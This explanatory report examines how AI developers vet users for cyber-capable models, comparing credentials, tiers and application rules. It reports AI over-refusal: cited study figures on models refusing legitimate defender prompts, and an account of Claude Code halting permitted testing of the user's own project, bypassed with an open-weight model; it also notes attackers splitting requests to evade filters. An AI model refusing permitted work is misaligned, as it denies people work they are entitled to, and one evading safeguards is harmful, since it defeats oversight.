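# Vetting users of AI models with dangerous cyber capabilities, and whether credentials show who can be trusted

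## Why access depends on who is asking

In a trusted access programme, an AI developer loosens a model's safeguards, or opens a restricted model, for users it has vetted. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, run two prominent ones. Both started in 2026, as the companies' models became so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that neither company wanted to offer those skills to everyone. Applicants prove who they are and describe their work. Many also supply a credential, which is evidence of their standing that someone else has issued or recorded, such as a certificate, an employer or a published record of work. The programmes rest in good part on the assumption that people with credentials misuse the models less than people without them.

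### One exploit, two users

Suppose the maintainer of a web server suspects that an overlong file name makes the server write past the end of a block of memory. Many such bugs are harmless, and a team with a hundred of them needs to know which to fix first. So the maintainer writes an exploit, a small program that sends the server a file name designed to trigger the bug. If the server then runs a command it should have rejected, the flaw is real and urgent. After patching the server, the maintainer runs the exploit again to check that it now fails. Security workers call such a program a proof of concept, but someone could also use it to break into a stranger's unpatched server.

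Dual-use work serves defence or attack depending on who does it and with whose permission. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone about to patch the code or someone about to attack it. The wording, including the word "my", does not show which of them is asking.

Measuring the danger of an answer more precisely still doesn't show who should receive it. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of how well models handle cybersecurity requests, separates security analysis, proof-of-concept generation and the execution of exploits. It scores each answer by how much of the remaining effort towards real misuse the answer would remove. A developer can use that score to decide which answers need restricted access, but not which users to give access to, because a software maintainer and an attacker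 would receive the same exploit with the same score.

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) argues that the harm of a request in the grey zone depends on who made it and why, so a system that works from text alone has to guess. Some guesses turn away honest users, while others let attackers through. Attackers can exploit this by splitting a plainly harmful request into a series of ordinary-looking questions. Users can explain who they are and why they are asking, but an attacker can type the same explanation as an honest user.

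Models have sometimes refused more often when users honestly explained their purpose. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 prompts that American college students wrote while defending live systems against professional attackers in a competition, so every prompt was legitimate. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts, counting evasive and watered-down answers as refusals. They refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the rest. They also refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the student's defensive role or the sanctioned competition, against 11.6% of those that did not.

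That last gap might only mean that students explained themselves when they were asking for something sensitive. But when the researchers removed the statements, refusals on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that drop may be due to chance, since they rewrote prompts that had already failed once. The models are old and the percentages are out of date, but refusals are still a problem for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models.

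Campbell and colleagues suspect that training had taught the models to treat claims of permission as a trick, because people trying to defeat safeguards make such claims so often. They propose training models to infer intent from a longer stretch of conversation. Wybitul would answer that the user supplies the whole conversation, and that seems right for a patient attacker. A longer history makes a cover story harder to keep up, but it adds no facts from outside the chat.

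Whether a security test is allowed can depend on who owns the code. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, describes how a product engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for simple flaws in the engineer's own project. Claude found one that took a single line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Anthropic's usage policy expressly allows people to test systems they own, but the filter had no way to determine who owned this one. The engineer finished the job with an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run without the developer's filters. This is one person's account, and it leaves out which Claude model was involved.

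By 2025 several authors had proposed that developers use evidence about the user from outside the conversation. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposed that developers block requests for proof-of-concept exploits from most users but answer them for authorised researchers, potentially tens of thousands of people. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggested that developers could vet users before giving them access to a dual-use capability, just as governments require banks to identify their customers and exclude known scammers.

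### What loosening the safeguards changes

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and they also run classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers and block those they rate as dangerous. Both safeguards are strict on models open to everyone. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes safeguards on its general models that "block most cyber work", though the company says that ordinary code review, patching known problems and sorting security alerts need no special access.

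OpenAI can loosen a model's classifiers and its trained refusals separately, and loosening the refusals has a much larger effect. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with all its safeguards on. Approved users of the lower access tier, Daybreak Blue, get the same model without the classifiers. That version completed only 2.0%, because the trained refusals still blocked nearly all the requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and reserves for the higher tier, Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. It was the only model to comply with a sample request for a tool to decrypt the Chrome browser's cookies on a Mac without the system's permission prompts. Criminals use such tools to take over people's logged-in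 accounts, and a red team imitating them would want one too.

Anthropic varies the classifiers by tier. Its Defense Access tier covers work such as incident response and malware analysis, and Red Team Access adds penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports the company's results for Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 attack tasks. For a user outside the programme, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. They blocked 46 tasks with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as without safeguards.

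On those tasks, the classifiers no longer block anything once a red team has been admitted. The remaining protection comes from admitting the right people and monitoring what they do. Some uses are still banned in every tier. Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* lists mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also bans any request with "stated malicious intent", which catches only attackers who reveal their intent.

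Some ways of sharing a model's abilities require less trust in the user. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) identifies the greatest risk as direct access, where a malicious user can steer the model. A customer who receives only a finished patch from a security product has much less opportunity to do harm. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry added risk from both misuse and misalignment. Vetting users does not address misalignment, in which the model itself acts against its user's wishes.

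### Five things "trustworthy" can mean

A developer that calls a user trustworthy may mean any of five separate things. Identity means the applicant really is the person or registered organisation named on the form. Skill means they can handle an exploit without breaking the system under test. Authorisation means a system's owner has given them permission to test it. Intent means they have no plan to do harm. Custody means they can keep the account out of other people's hands.

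A person can meet some conditions for trust and fail others. A capable tester with an honest purpose may probe a server that the client's contract doesn't cover, and so lack authorisation. A thief may steal a well-meaning researcher's password and get all the access that vetting granted the researcher. An employee with a verified name, real skill and a signed contract may still be an insider, someone who misuses properly granted access, for example by selling what the model finds.

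Anthropic accepts a wide range of evidence, and the table sets its main kinds, together with employment and government clearances, against the five meanings.

| Evidence | What it addresses | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Government photo ID, live selfie | Identity of a person | No bearing on the other four |
| Business registration | Identity of an organisation | Silent on who will use the account |
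| Certificates in attacking systems (OSCP, GPEN, CREST Registered Tester) | Skill | The same skill serves an attacker |
| Public record: credit for a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws), research, conference talks | Skill, and some sign of intent | One reported flaw does not exclude another kept back |
| Standing of a firm: testing accreditation, membership of FIRST (an association of incident-response teams) | Identity and skill of the firm | Covers the firm more than each employee |
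| Security audits of an organisation (ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2) | Custody | Concerns the organisation's controls, not its purposes |
| Employment in a security team | Identity, and authorisation on the employer's own systems | Stops at the employer's systems |
| Client contract or reference | Authorisation for one past job | Does not carry over to the next target |
| Background check or government clearance | Intent, by way of past conduct | Cannot detect a first offence |

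A standing credential cannot easily show that a user is authorised to run a test, because authorisation applies to a particular system at a particular time. Anthropic therefore asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This confirmation is an attestation, which is a statement signed by the applicant. Applicants also attest that their staff have passed background checks and that their accounts have strong login protection. An attestation is only as reliable as the person who signs it, but a false one gives the developer grounds to end access.

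The table contains the least evidence about intent. Most of the evidence concerns identity, skill or custody, and the two kinds that relate to intent rely on what a person did in the past.

### Why credential holders might be safer

No document shows what a person intends to do, so the claim that credential holders are safer has to be an inference. There is a serious case for it, because a certified tester at an accredited firm has a lot to lose. One proven abuse could end the tester's career, drive away the firm's clients and lead to prosecution, while someone with a throwaway account would lose only the account.

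The tester is also easy to find. Wybitul considers this the main use of identity checks, which give investigators a record to follow and deter some people from attempting misuse. For more dangerous material, Wybitul would rely on professional certifications as a sign that the holder can handle such material responsibly.

Other people have also vetted the tester. An employer interviewed them, an examiner watched them work, colleagues would notice odd behaviour, and an investigator may have checked their past. Each had a chance to stop a bad actor, and the developer benefits from all that scrutiny by reading a few documents. An impostor would have to get past all of these people or spend months earning real credentials, which would deter most opportunists.

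In *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI says that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". It describes the first participants as firms already "world-renowned" for security and seeks further teams with a "proven track record". These reasons are based on reputation, and the announcement gives no figures on misuse to support them.

Credentials help a reviewer decide on applications only if certified users misuse the model less often than equally capable users who have the same access but no certificate. Showing that certified testers behave better than the general public is not enough, because most people could do little with an exploit anyway. The harm per case also matters, since someone certified in attacking systems could do more damage than a beginner.

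An AI company can do harm by giving an attacker access to dangerous capabilities or by refusing a defender, who is then left with weaker tools than competitors have. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a new centre of power in the industry, with AI companies helping to decide which defenders get the most advanced capabilities.

### The programmes of 2026

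- 5 February: OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity to meet fewer obstacles in security work, and teams that needed more permissive models could ask to join by invitation.
- 7 April: Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company would withhold its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. Selected organisations responsible for critical software received it instead: 11 launch partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others.
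- 14 April: OpenAI added tiers to Trusted Access and a model with fewer refusals, GPT-5.4-Cyber. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* gave the planned scale as thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams.
- 10 August: OpenAI divided Daybreak, its programme for defenders, into the Blue and Red tiers and released GPT-5.6-Cyber to the second. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* later counted 2,000 approved organisations.
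- 6 October: Anthropic relaunched its Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. According to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), it merged Glasswing with an earlier scheme that had loosened safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models. Glasswing's members moved to the top tier, Specialized Access, for organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic vets them together with the US government.

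## Choosing which defenders to admit

A developer has to decide whom its programme is for before it can judge any application. The same model could be offered to the makers of operating systems or to freelance researchers. The choice affects which software gets repaired first, since a company usually starts by scanning its own code.

### Matching access to danger

*Asymmetry by Design* set out a general method for this choice, called differential access, in which a developer distributes a model's hacking abilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. The paper argued that developers had often considered only how people could misuse an ability, without asking which defenders could use it safely. Withholding an ability from everyone is also dangerous, because attackers may steal a model, build their own or use an open one slightly less capable than the best. Defenders would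 then face attacks they have had no chance to prepare for.

The method has three approaches. For abilities that carry little risk, developers *promote access* by releasing the model openly, or by encouraging particular defenders to adopt it through early access or financial help. For riskier abilities, they *manage access* by checking who users are and giving trusted ones more than the public gets. When a model could give ordinary criminals the abilities of a state, developers *deny by default* and admit only a few defenders. At the extreme, only the developer and governments would use it.

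The framework rates how dangerous a model is using a scale from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The scale runs from 0 (no skill in security) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). If a model scores 2 on one kind of task and 5 on another, the developer should treat it as a 5.

That score helps a developer decide how selective to be. The developer chooses among defenders by rating each one on two qualities, criticality and maturity. Criticality is how much depends on the organisation, judged by factors such as its number of users, its market share and the services that would stop if it failed. Maturity is how well the organisation secures itself, and whether it has the staff and systems to use an AI tool. Defenders should also meet a baseline before they receive advanced abilities: moderately good security, no history of malicious behaviour, no major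 regulatory violations, a way to monitor how staff use the model, and a record of resolving security incidents.

Organisations that score high on both qualities, such as Apple or Microsoft, are "keystone defenders" and come first. "Low-maturity critical actors", such as power and water companies, have equal priority because they matter a great deal, but they often lack AI expertise. Many of their control systems are decades old and have no connection to outside networks, so adding an AI tool can mean rebuilding them. "Force multipliers", such as independent researchers and universities, come second. Few people depend on them directly, but they can quickly use a new tool to find flaws in shared software.

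The baseline can conflict with this ranking. A small water company may rank first because of its importance but fail the baseline because it can't run the model safely. *Asymmetry by Design* would avoid this problem by giving the tools to the security firms and equipment makers that serve such companies.

Independent researchers would probably be among the first to lose access if a model suddenly became more capable or people began to misuse it more. The stated reason is that they are numerous and scattered, which makes them hard to oversee. That is a fair reason for caution, but it doesn't show that independent researchers behave worse than employees.

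### Four example schemes

The framework ends with four schemes that a developer could run, and could combine for models of different strength.

| Scheme | Approach | Who gets access | What they do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: infrastructure accelerator | Promote access | Many start-ups and established vendors that serve the energy sector | Build products that detect intrusions or unsafe settings |
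| B: authorisation for researchers | Manage access | Many independent and academic researchers | Find flaws and write exploits, especially for open-source software |
| C: rapid response force | Manage access | A small group of keystone defenders | Find and fix flaws in their own software before release |
| D: testing as a service | Deny by default | Very few direct users | Attack other organisations' systems on request and report the weaknesses |

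Under Scheme D, the developer doesn't have to trust the defender with the model, but the defender has to trust whoever runs it. A power company, for example, would have to open sensitive systems to an outside operator. If an intelligence agency took part, the company might also fear that the agency would keep any flaws it found for its own use.

Scheme B is the closest of the four to the programmes that now take applications from individuals. A filter blocks exploit requests from everyone except authorised researchers. A researcher applies for authorisation, perhaps through a bug bounty programme, in which companies pay outsiders who report flaws. The developer verifies the researcher's identity at sign-up, and the researcher logs in again each time they want the advanced features. For access, researchers might have to accept more detailed logging and use multi-factor authentication, which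 requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The developer then watches for signs that someone has stolen an account or is abusing one.

Authorised researchers can be given partial access. *Asymmetry by Design* illustrates this with a set of tiers. Researchers are in a middle tier, where they could use a model to write a proof of concept for a flaw but not to get a detailed plan for attacking a named target. Major software makers are in the top tier and would have almost no restrictions.

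The scheme depends on a filter that sorts requests accurately and resists attempts to trick it, and on a good rule for choosing researchers. HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, has more than a million registered users, but most are probably inactive or hobbyists, so having an account there shows very little. Detailed logs could expose clients' secrets or unfixed flaws, and a rival developer could win customers by logging less. Developers may also hesitate to offer exploits at all because they fear liability for the damage. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests that governments offer a safe harbour, or legal protection, to developers that keep to agreed safeguards and to independent researchers who use their tools.

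### Anthropic's invited list

Glasswing's launch partners closely fit the description of keystone defenders. *Asymmetry by Design* profiles six examples outside government: Apple, Microsoft, Linux, Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike and Cisco. *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) names five of them as partners, and the Linux Foundation was also a partner. Partners could scan open-source code as well as their own systems and were to share what they learned with the industry.

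Anthropic says it started with a small group so that the first members could find and fix flaws before models with similar abilities became generally available. By late May, it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, by Anthropic's count. The slow part was now confirming flaws, reporting them to the software's owners and getting them patched, rather than finding them.

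That is a good argument for admitting organisations that own important code, because they can fix the flaws they find. It is a weaker argument for admitting a hospital that runs other companies' software, since the hospital mostly needs patches from those companies.

On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, from more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that many of them maintain code that other organisations rely on, and that the group added industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before getting the model. The partners were alike in how much damage an attacker could do. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

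OpenAI had already criticised this kind of selection in April, without naming Anthropic. In *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), it argued against confining such models to "a very small number of approved partners", on the grounds that attackers would not wait and that criminals could already do real harm with models well below the best.

Anthropic agrees that a short list cannot last. In its June announcement, it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers were likely to need the most advanced tools. It also predicted that many other companies would have models as strong as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. It defended the short list by saying that general release needed safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work, and that no developer it knew of had built them. The two companies therefore disagreed mainly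 about how fast to widen access and how to choose people in the meantime.

### OpenAI's case for broad access

When OpenAI expanded Trusted Access in April, it wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted "clear, objective criteria", such as identity verification, and planned to automate the process over time. OpenAI later counted 2,000 approved organisations, about ten times as many as Anthropic had invited to Glasswing by June.

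An identity check should give the same result whoever runs it, so it leaves little room for favouritism, but it establishes only who the applicant is. For its more permissive models, OpenAI went back to selecting users. It offered GPT-5.4-Cyber first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. In May, CyberScoop reported, the company offered its general model to businesses, a version with trusted access to security professionals, and the most capable version only for specialised work under controlled conditions.

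The action plan bases OpenAI's tiers on "trust, mission need, and defensive impact". It gives priority to companies whose work protects thousands or millions of other people, starting with finance. These are judgements about how critical a company's work is. OpenAI named 17 early participants in April, eight of them banks or investment firms. At least four of the 17 (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia) were also in Glasswing.

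Anthropic's remark about missing safeguards counts against opening the strongest models widely. OpenAI had judged in April that its existing safeguards were sufficient to release its general models broadly, but that models trained to refuse less needed tighter control. That answers the objection for the general models, but OpenAI also concedes by it that identity checks alone are not enough for the more permissive ones.

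Broad eligibility doesn't help a defender who lacks the money or staff to use the model. OpenAI planned to reach small hospitals, schools and water utilities through intermediaries, such as firms that run security for many clients. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes building the models into security partners' products and services. In September the company also committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support over six months. Mboizi (2026), in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*, reported that defenders with few resources would have priority.

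Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's method. In October, it replaced the invited list with tiers that security teams can apply for. Vetted organisations can also get access to its newest restricted model, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, through verification programmes.

### Importance is no guide to intent

Criticality and maturity measure how much a defender matters and how well it is run, but not whether its staff mean well. Suppose an engineer at a browser maker uses Mythos to find a serious flaw, then sells it to criminals. The company is just as critical as before, because it has as many users, and having so many users also makes the flaw unusually valuable. The company's maturity helps only if its controls stop the engineer or it detects the sale from its logs.

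Anthropic's figure of 100 million people has the same limit. It estimates how many people an attack on a partner would harm, which is a strong reason to help that partner, but it doesn't indicate whether the people who will use the model are honest.

*Asymmetry by Design* tells developers to consider how likely an organisation is to misuse AI. It suggests using past incidents, outside audits, security certifications and references from peers as evidence, all of which concern the organisation rather than the individual employee. For Scheme C, it suggests removing a model's abilities in other fields, such as biology, partly because of the risk from insiders. That limits what an insider could do with the model but doesn't help identify one.

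Maturity is more useful against outsiders. A well-run company's passwords are harder to steal, and it should notice a stolen account sooner. But important companies, however well run, also attract more capable attackers, and *Asymmetry by Design* warns that attackers may respond to selective access by hacking the chosen defenders.

Starting with large companies can still be reasonable. If a browser maker can protect a billion people and a freelancer can protect a thousand, the browser maker may deserve the first place even if its staff are no more honest. But choosing it for that reason is no evidence that credentialed users are safer, because a developer could draw up the same list without considering users' intentions.

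### Developers as judges of their competitors

The developers that choose defenders also sell security products. Anthropic's Claude Security scans code and suggests patches, and OpenAI's Codex Security does similar work. Both overlap with what security companies sell. Nolan reported that when news of Mythos first came out in March, shares in seven of those companies, including CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, fell 5% to 11%. Investors worried that customers would need traditional security products less.

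The developers have admitted some of their rivals. Anthropic gave Mythos to Google, a direct competitor in AI, and OpenAI's first participants included all three of the security companies just named. This is some evidence of fair dealing, but these were easy cases. Leaving out Google, for example, would have been indefensible, because billions of people use its browser and phone software. A better test would be whether Anthropic admits a small start-up whose scanner competes with Claude Security and whose absence few people would notice.

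The conflict can arise even if nobody acts in bad faith. Staff choosing among hundreds of applicants will find it easier to trust companies they already work with, and those companies then gain experience with the model that helps their next application. *Asymmetry by Design* warns that selective access may raise competition and antitrust problems, and urges developers to be open about how they choose. Published criteria would let a rejected company see which requirement it had missed. They would help less where the criterion is the developer's estimate of how many people an attack might affect, because the applicant cannot easily check it.

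### Governments as customers and gatekeepers

The US government was not clearly a more neutral judge, because in 2026 it had interests of its own. In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations to Glasswing, for a total of about 120. It cited security and a shortage of computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional members with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The June expansion was about twice the size of the one the White House had opposed.

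The government was also a prospective customer. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies use Mythos even though the administration had declared Anthropic a risk to the government's supply chain. An objection about capacity could come from a customer protecting its own access to the model as easily as from an official worried about safety. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) noted that the government and Anthropic had also quarrelled over the company's refusal to let the military use its software unconditionally.

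On 12 June the Commerce Department went much further, barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards for general use. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order gave no details, but that the company understood the government to be concerned about a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the method had revealed only a few simple flaws that other public models could also find.

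Nationality proved a poor way to separate defenders from attackers. Ten days before the order, Anthropic had invited organisations from countries friendly to the United States, including Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. The order cut off their staff along with everyone else's. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that it also affected the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, which had been using the latest Mythos. More than 100 security researchers objected that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

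The government then made its own list. In a 26 June letter described by Fortune (2026), the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) put the number at around 100, all American. That was about half as many organisations as Anthropic had admitted or invited. Four days later the department lifted the controls completely.

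Both companies want governments to have some part in the choice. OpenAI wants them to identify the sectors and public services where the models could do the most good, and to share information about threats. Anthropic thinks governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts, and says the June order met none of those standards. A more modest attempt at a procedure had stalled in May. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported that the president was due to sign an order on sharing AI-discovered flaws with critical institutions before a model's release, but that the signing was postponed after the president and the technology industry objected.

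Dividing the decision between developers and governments would make sense. Developers know best what their models can do and can watch how people use them, while governments know more about hostile states and have the authority to stop a release. Neither needs to handpick the defenders, because a developer or an independent accreditor could apply published rules. A refused applicant could appeal to someone who doesn't compete with them.

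## How an application is checked

Anthropic and OpenAI both have written rules for applications, but Anthropic publishes much more of them. A penetration-testing firm can see which documents it will need before applying to Anthropic. OpenAI publishes what each tier allows and the broad factors it considers, but not what evidence would be enough. Both companies change their rules often, and those described below applied at the beginning of December 2026.

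### Proving who is applying

Applicants to Anthropic verify either as individuals or as businesses. Anthropic warns them to choose carefully, because anyone who verifies as an individual can get only Defense Access, the lowest tier.

According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual applicant photographs a passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic requires the physical original rather than a scan, photocopy or digital licence, and doesn't accept student cards or staff badges. Someone applying for an organisation goes through the same check and also gives the organisation's legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona Identities, runs the process and holds the images. A check can fail because of a blurry photo or an expired card, and applicants get several attempts.

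This step confirms only who the applicant is. The selfie makes a stolen passport harder to use, but a convicted hacker with a valid passport could pass because the step doesn't include a background check.

It also doesn't confirm that an applicant works for the company on the form. Anthropic partly addresses this by accepting applications only from an owner or administrator of the organisation's account, and by telling applicants to use an email address at the organisation's own domain if it has one. Someone with both that access and a company email address probably represents the company, unless they have broken into an administrator's account.

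OpenAI checks individuals in a different order. They must secure their accounts, which includes registering a physical security key, before they can start the identity check. They also need a paid plan and must be at least 18. OpenAI does not offer the programme in every region, and it may verify large customers through a separate process for organisations.

OpenAI publishes little about which identity documents it accepts for Daybreak. Its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, which covers OpenAI's services in general, gives a copy of a government-issued ID as an example and says the company cannot make exceptions.

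### Describing the work and choosing a tier

Applicants to Anthropic then describe their security work and how they would use the model. OpenAI asks organisations for similar information on its form, *Request Daybreak Access*. One of the first questions is whether the applicant is a government body or works for one. OpenAI acknowledges on the form that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

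A description is the closest either company comes to asking about intent, and an attacker can write a convincing one. It is more useful later, when the developer can compare it with what the user does. If an applicant who claimed to analyse malware then spends a month writing exploits for one company's servers, a reviewer can ask about the discrepancy.

The work also determines the tier. The table sets out the tiers that Anthropic and OpenAI offer.

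| Tier | Main permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming and ranking flaws | Individuals and organisations | None by default for organisations | Two days |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Penetration tests, exploit development, building attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
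| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Attack tests on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Individuals and organisations | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Penetration tests, exploit development, controlled research into flaws | Organisations | Not stated | Not stated |

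Access within OpenAI's two tiers, Blue and Red, varies by model. Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra keep their standard safeguards unless the user has Red. Red organisations automatically qualify for GPT-5.6-Cyber but need another approval to use its successor, GPT-6 Cyber. Individuals cannot apply for Red, though some have it as an exception.

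An organisation that applies to Anthropic for Red Team Access but qualifies only for Defense Access gets the lower tier while the review continues, so applying for too high a tier has little downside except paperwork. Running a power station or a bank isn't enough to qualify for Specialized Access, the top tier. Anthropic expects most such operators to need only Defense Access, and those that want Specialized Access must list the tasks they can't do with Red Team Access.

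Anthropic leaves much of the vetting to the customer. Once Anthropic has approved a red team, the customer's administrator can add people from the team named in the application, up to the limit of 75 users, without applying again. Defense Access has no default limit, and on Anthropic's Team plan every user in the organisation gets access automatically. The identity check covers only the applicant, so for everyone else Anthropic relies on the organisation to know whom it has hired and to give access to the right people.

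Anthropic's initial approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems. A firm that wants to use Claude on a client's network must get a further approval for each service it sells. In a "managed service", the firm's own staff operate the model and the client receives a finished report or patch. In a "constrained product", clients use a defensive tool but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products in which clients can prompt the model themselves. These rules follow from Anthropic's concern about direct access to its models.

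OpenAI limits Daybreak to internal work and sends companies with customer-facing products to a separate partner programme. Users may test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission.

### Which applicants need a certificate

To get Defense Access from Anthropic, applicants verify their identity, describe their work and accept the terms. Organisations also attest to some basic account security. Defense Access does not require a certificate or other proof of skill. Red Team Access requires stricter security and further evidence, and the evidence required depends on the kind of applicant.

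| Applicant | Evidence | Certificates held by staff |
|---|---|---|
| In-house red team | Proof of a security programme; the team's name, leader and approximate size; confirmation that someone with authority approves each test in advance; one proof of skill | One of three options. The others are public work, such as research or talks, and a redacted internal test report |
| Government red team | The same, without proof of a security programme | One of the same three options |
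| Testing firm | One of four, in the firm's name: authority to assign CVE numbers, full membership of FIRST, a recent CVE credit, or a testing accreditation | Not asked for |
| Smaller testing firm with none of those four | Business registration at least a year old; public information about its services; a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months | Compulsory, for at least two testers |

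A certificate is therefore compulsory only for a small testing firm with no standing of its own. Anthropic gives OSCP, GPEN and CREST Registered Tester as examples of certificates that would count. Applicants could confuse the CREST Registered Tester certificate, which a person earns by passing an exam, with CREST accreditation, which belongs to a company. A CREST-accredited company doesn't have to name any certified staff. Neither does a firm accredited under CHECK, a British government scheme for penetration testers, or approved under FedRAMP to assess cloud services for the US government.

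An in-house team can show Anthropic that it has a security programme by submitting the cybersecurity section of the latest annual report, a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a SOC 2 Type II audit report, or proof of a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. Operators of critical infrastructure can instead show that they are subject to their sector's security rules, and must also supply their listing in the sector's registry. Most of this evidence concerns custody, because an organisation with audited controls should be better at protecting its accounts. The team's certificates or test report relate to skill, and the confirmation about approved tests relates to authorisation.

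Red Team applicants attest that they carry out background checks on their staff's past conduct, but Anthropic doesn't ask for the results. No other requirement addresses intent more directly.

Each requirement for small firms makes a sham company harder to set up. An attacker could register a company in an afternoon, but would have to wait a year or buy an older one. The attacker would also need a document from a recent job and two people who had passed a hard exam. A patient criminal group could do all of that, but most opportunists probably wouldn't, so a paper check has the best chance of stopping them.

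The CVE option is much easier. A firm with one recent credit meets the published evidence requirement even if it has no certified testers and opened last month. This is defensible because a credit usually means that someone found a real flaw and told the owner, which shows honesty as well as skill. But a CVE can describe a trivial bug, and Anthropic sets no minimum severity. AI tools are also making flaws easier to find, so a single credit is probably weaker evidence of skill than it was a few years ago. It seems odd to accept one credit in place of two certificates, a year in business and a satisfied client.

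Anthropic says that meeting the listed requirements doesn't guarantee approval, so reviewers can presumably turn down a firm whose only credit looks weak. Reviewers prefer evidence they can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry or a page on the website of the body that issued a certificate. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough, and the name on each document must match the applicant's. These checks should catch most forged certificates, but they can't identify a dishonest applicant whose certificate is real.

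OpenAI hasn't published a list of this kind for Daybreak and doesn't ask for a certificate in its public instructions. It says it considers four factors: "identity and trust verification", "risk considerations", the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Risk could include intent, custody or the country where the applicant works. The last factor concerns how much good the applicant could do, which doesn't show what the applicant intends to do.

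OpenAI may also ask about an organisation's security capabilities and request information that helps it assess trust. A certificate might well help, but an applicant can't tell whether OpenAI would value it more than a published record of work. For the Red tier, OpenAI requires "stronger verification", which it does not define. A large contract doesn't guarantee access to either tier.

### Decisions and refusals

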